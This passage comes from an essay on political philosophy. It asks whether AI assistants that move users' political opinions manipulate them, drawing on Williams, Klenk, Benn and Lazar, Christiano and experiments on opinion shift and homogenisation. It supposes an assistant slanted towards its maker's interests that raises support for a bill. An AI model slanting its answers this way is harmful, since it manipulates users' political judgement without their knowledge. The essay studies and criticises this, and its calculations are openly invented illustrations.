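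To apply the test, a critic would need evidence about the assistant's answers, their effect on users and the company's role in producing them. Researchers could ask the assistant identical questions about its maker and a rival firm, and compare the replies. If they then told a random half of users about any slant they found, and support for the bill in that half rose from 45% to 52%, seven of the ten points would have depended on users not knowing about the slant. The remaining three might come from accurate information or from habit. The company's training instructions would show whether anyone intended the result.

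Asking users why they oppose the bill would be less useful. Dowding (2006) denies that people have privileged access to their own reasons for acting in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, a discussion of Lukes. He also distinguishes those who knowingly dominate others from those who don't realise they do. An assistant might favour its maker only because its training data included the company's press releases. That would make the company less blameworthy, but the ten points would be no better as evidence of consent.

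We can't infer the company's interest from the direction of the shift either. A large company may want a regulator if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with the rules, and an assistant that praised regulation would then raise the same suspicion.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) suggests that this kind of shift is possible. The researchers asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards, their opinions had also moved towards it. The researchers chose the slant, so the study doesn't show that any company slants its assistant in its own favour.

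Williams's shorter statement is about coercive power, and a company that people can stop using coerces them much less than a state does. The fuller version is about power in general, so it applies more easily to the company. As with road pricing, people who don't use the assistant would still have to live with the result of the referendum.

### Why road pricing is different

Williams's test probably doesn't apply to the original complaint. Support for road pricing doesn't justify the company's power, and the company apparently gains nothing from the policy. The assistant may have raised support by three points by mistake, or by giving good arguments. Either way, a critic who relies only on this test has no grounds to object.

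The case would be different if the company also sold the cameras that record number plates. Williams suggests extending the test to other moral beliefs, in cases where a person learns that she accepts a claim only because of another party's power and that the claim serves that party's interests. The extended test could cover a driver who thinks road pricing is fair only because the camera seller's assistant told her so. It wouldn't cover Marta if she had also compared the scheme with one abroad, because the assistant would not be her only reason for thinking it fair.

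Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source of the influence. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk says that Othello's belief would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, because manipulation depends on how Iago influenced him. On this account an accidental slant towards road pricing could manipulate people even if nobody gained from it. The critic would have to name the injustice, for example that the assistant denied users information they were entitled to, and this again requires a view of what people are owed.

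### Influences that no longer cancel out

Interested or not, a single source that reaches everybody can do something that many small sources usually can't. In another invented calculation, 1,000 independent sources each reach 10,000 of the country's 10 million adults. Each is equally likely to raise or lower its audience's support for a policy by 3 points. Most of these shifts cancel out, and the standard deviation of the national shift, which measures its typical size, is

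$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.09 \text{ points.}$$

One source that reaches everybody moves the whole country by 3 points, up or down.

Whether the sources are independent matters more here than how many there are. If any two of the 1,000 sources lean the same way 55% of the time instead of 50%, the typical national shift is ten times as large. The same thing happens if many of them are different brands built on the same AI model.

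| Arrangement | Typical national shift | People, net |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent sources | 0.09 points | 9,500 |
| 1,000 sources, any two agreeing 55% of the time | 0.95 points | 95,000 |
| 600 sources built on one model, 400 independent | 1.8 points | 180,000 |
| One source | 3 points | 300,000 |

Hayek, who trusted competing influences to limit any one producer's power, could point to the first row. A critic could point to the third row, because a country may have hundreds of AI products while one model is the source of most of their influence.

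The calculation doesn't show whether the influence is wrong. Each audience moves by 3 points in every row, so if all the sources lied, they would deceive about the same number of people in each case, though the lies of 1,000 sources would roughly cancel out in a referendum. A single source might also be moving the country towards the truth. Spreading influence widely therefore reduces the chance of a large improvement as well as the risk of a large error.

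### Power over a population

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar make the loss of cancellation part of a broader complaint about targeted advertising, news feeds and recommender systems. They distinguish the interactional criticism that a system wrongs particular people from the structural criticism that it produces a bad distribution of power, knowledge or resources.

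They find the interactional criticism fairly weak. They conclude that online behavioural advertising isn't significantly more effective than ordinary advertising, and they compare addictive platforms with video games. They think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves the person with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen. An advertisement that gives someone a tiny chance of buying the wrong shoes scores low on both counts.

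Benn and Lazar's structural criticism concerns "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt has a small chance of success but the total effect on a group is large. Swaying a few per cent of voters can decide an election, although hardly any individual has a serious complaint. Benn and Lazar object mainly to a few people having this power, whatever the result.

Benn and Lazar use a different baseline for the bargain between users and technology companies, namely the terms users would demand if they could bargain together. One person's data is worth almost nothing, but everyone's data together is very valuable, and the companies decide what to do with it. This baseline is also hypothetical, and the public would first have to agree on what to ask for. But Benn and Lazar's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact terms. They argue that people who click "accept" one at a time haven't authorised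 a company to hold power over the whole population.

They also argue that manipulation damages democracy even when it fails. Voters who suspect that many of their fellow citizens are being controlled have less reason to listen to them. Critics who exaggerate mass manipulation may therefore do some of the same damage.

Some of this argument depends on facts that may have changed. Benn and Lazar wrote before people used chatbots widely, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and by Lin, a conversation with an AI persuaded people more than political advertising usually does. If assistants persuaded their users this way, those users would have stronger individual complaints than the targets of banner advertisements did. The structural complaint would remain even if the assistants persuaded nobody, because the companies would still know how well their influence worked while the public would have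 to guess.

### Unequal power over political judgement

Thomas Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, starts from the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power. Votes alone don't achieve this, because a voter also needs to understand how politics affects her interests and her moral aims. Christiano calls this informational power, and divides it into the ability to find and judge information and the ability to spread it. His ideal comparison is a fully informed society, where equal votes and equal rights to speak and stand for office would be enough.

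He explains the inequality with a simple model of two groups. Employers learn about law and politics through their work, because they need this knowledge to succeed, and they discuss it with other employers. Employees do simple jobs, follow orders and mostly talk to one another, so they pick up much less. They are no less intelligent, and they know when something has gone wrong for them, but they are less able to connect it with what politicians do. Richer people also pay for most political communication, and on average they want less redistribution than poorer people.

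A message that uses a half-truth or stirs up fear will therefore work better on employees. Christiano calls this objective manipulation when the sender exploits flaws in people's reasoning that they aren't responsible for, and when they would have chosen differently without those flaws. The last condition is a counterfactual baseline that compares people's choices with what they would have chosen if they had reasoned clearly, rather than if the sender had said nothing.

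Christiano isn't convinced that algorithms are special. Television advertisements are opaque to viewers too, and door-to-door campaigners also keep notes on voters. He thinks algorithms differ mainly in how much data they use, how precisely they target people and how fast they work. He calls his argument extremely speculative because research on algorithms in politics was still at an early stage.

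One of his two kinds of informational power can become more equal while the other becomes less equal. An assistant that explains a tax bill to a cleaner gives her some of what a lawyer learns at work, so it may make citizens more equal in their ability to judge information. But the company that trains the assistant gains a much larger share of the power to spread information. Whether political equality improves overall depends partly on whether the cleaner can tell when the explanation is slanted.

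For that reason, many of Christiano's remedies are meant to strengthen citizens. He recommends better schools in poor districts, stronger unions and more say for workers in running their companies, so that people learn about politics at work. He also suggests that platforms should show users diverse opinions, and that citizens could receive vouchers to fund associations that speak for them.

### How few providers, and how similar their users

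AI companies already reach very large audiences. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by OpenAI staff, reported about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or roughly 10% of the world's adults. That October, OpenAI put the figure at more than 800 million. These figures measure how many people one company reaches, not how far it shapes their politics. Most of the conversations in the 2025 paper were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and people who use ChatGPT for such tasks may get their political news elsewhere.

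If people rely on the same few assistants, their work or opinions may become more alike. Most of the direct evidence is about writing. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the ones people wrote unaided. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, even though the group's stories became less varied as a result.

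In a smaller 2024 study, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more similar when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, but not with the basic version. So the effect may depend on how a company trains its model, and isn't an inevitable result of using AI. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. This suggests that people may become more alike by moving towards one group's habits, rather than both groups moving towards each other.

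None of these studies shows that a country's political opinions have converged. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues comes closer, but two assistants with opposite slants would have pushed their users apart. An assistant that agreed with whatever each user already thought might keep opinions as varied as before, or make them more extreme. To measure convergence, researchers would have to track how much opinions vary among users and among non-users over several years, on questions where the assistant leans one way and on questions where it doesn't.

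### Schools and broadcasters are concentrated too

A defender of the company can reply that concentrated influence existed long before it. A national curriculum reaches almost every child, and for decades many countries had only one or two television channels. If a single powerful source is enough to show manipulation, then public schools and public broadcasters are manipulative too.

A critic should accept that concentration makes a large national shift possible, whoever controls the source, so she can't object to the assistant for that reason alone and excuse the schools. But she can point out that voters can replace the ministers who run public schools. Everyone can also see the same news bulletin, so a rival can quote it and complain, whereas an assistant gives its answers in millions of private conversations. These differences don't excuse every school or broadcaster, since some national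 channels have belonged to a private owner or taken orders from the government.

Williams's test sorts some of these cases by what they teach people to accept. The Chinese textbook reform is one of the clearer cases, because the government can't cite the approval its new textbooks added as independent evidence that its system is legitimate. The same applies to a democracy whose schools teach children that its constitution is fair. But pupils in a democracy can usually hear the constitution's critics and vote to change it, so their approval is less likely to depend only on what the school taught.

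State control isn't an easy remedy, since ministers could use the assistant to win approval for themselves. Benn and Lazar thought giving such power to governments, even democratic ones, would be worse than leaving it with the companies. They also thought only large companies could carry out the reforms they wanted, so breaking the companies up might not help either. They left the problem unsolved and called for new ways for people to govern their digital lives together.
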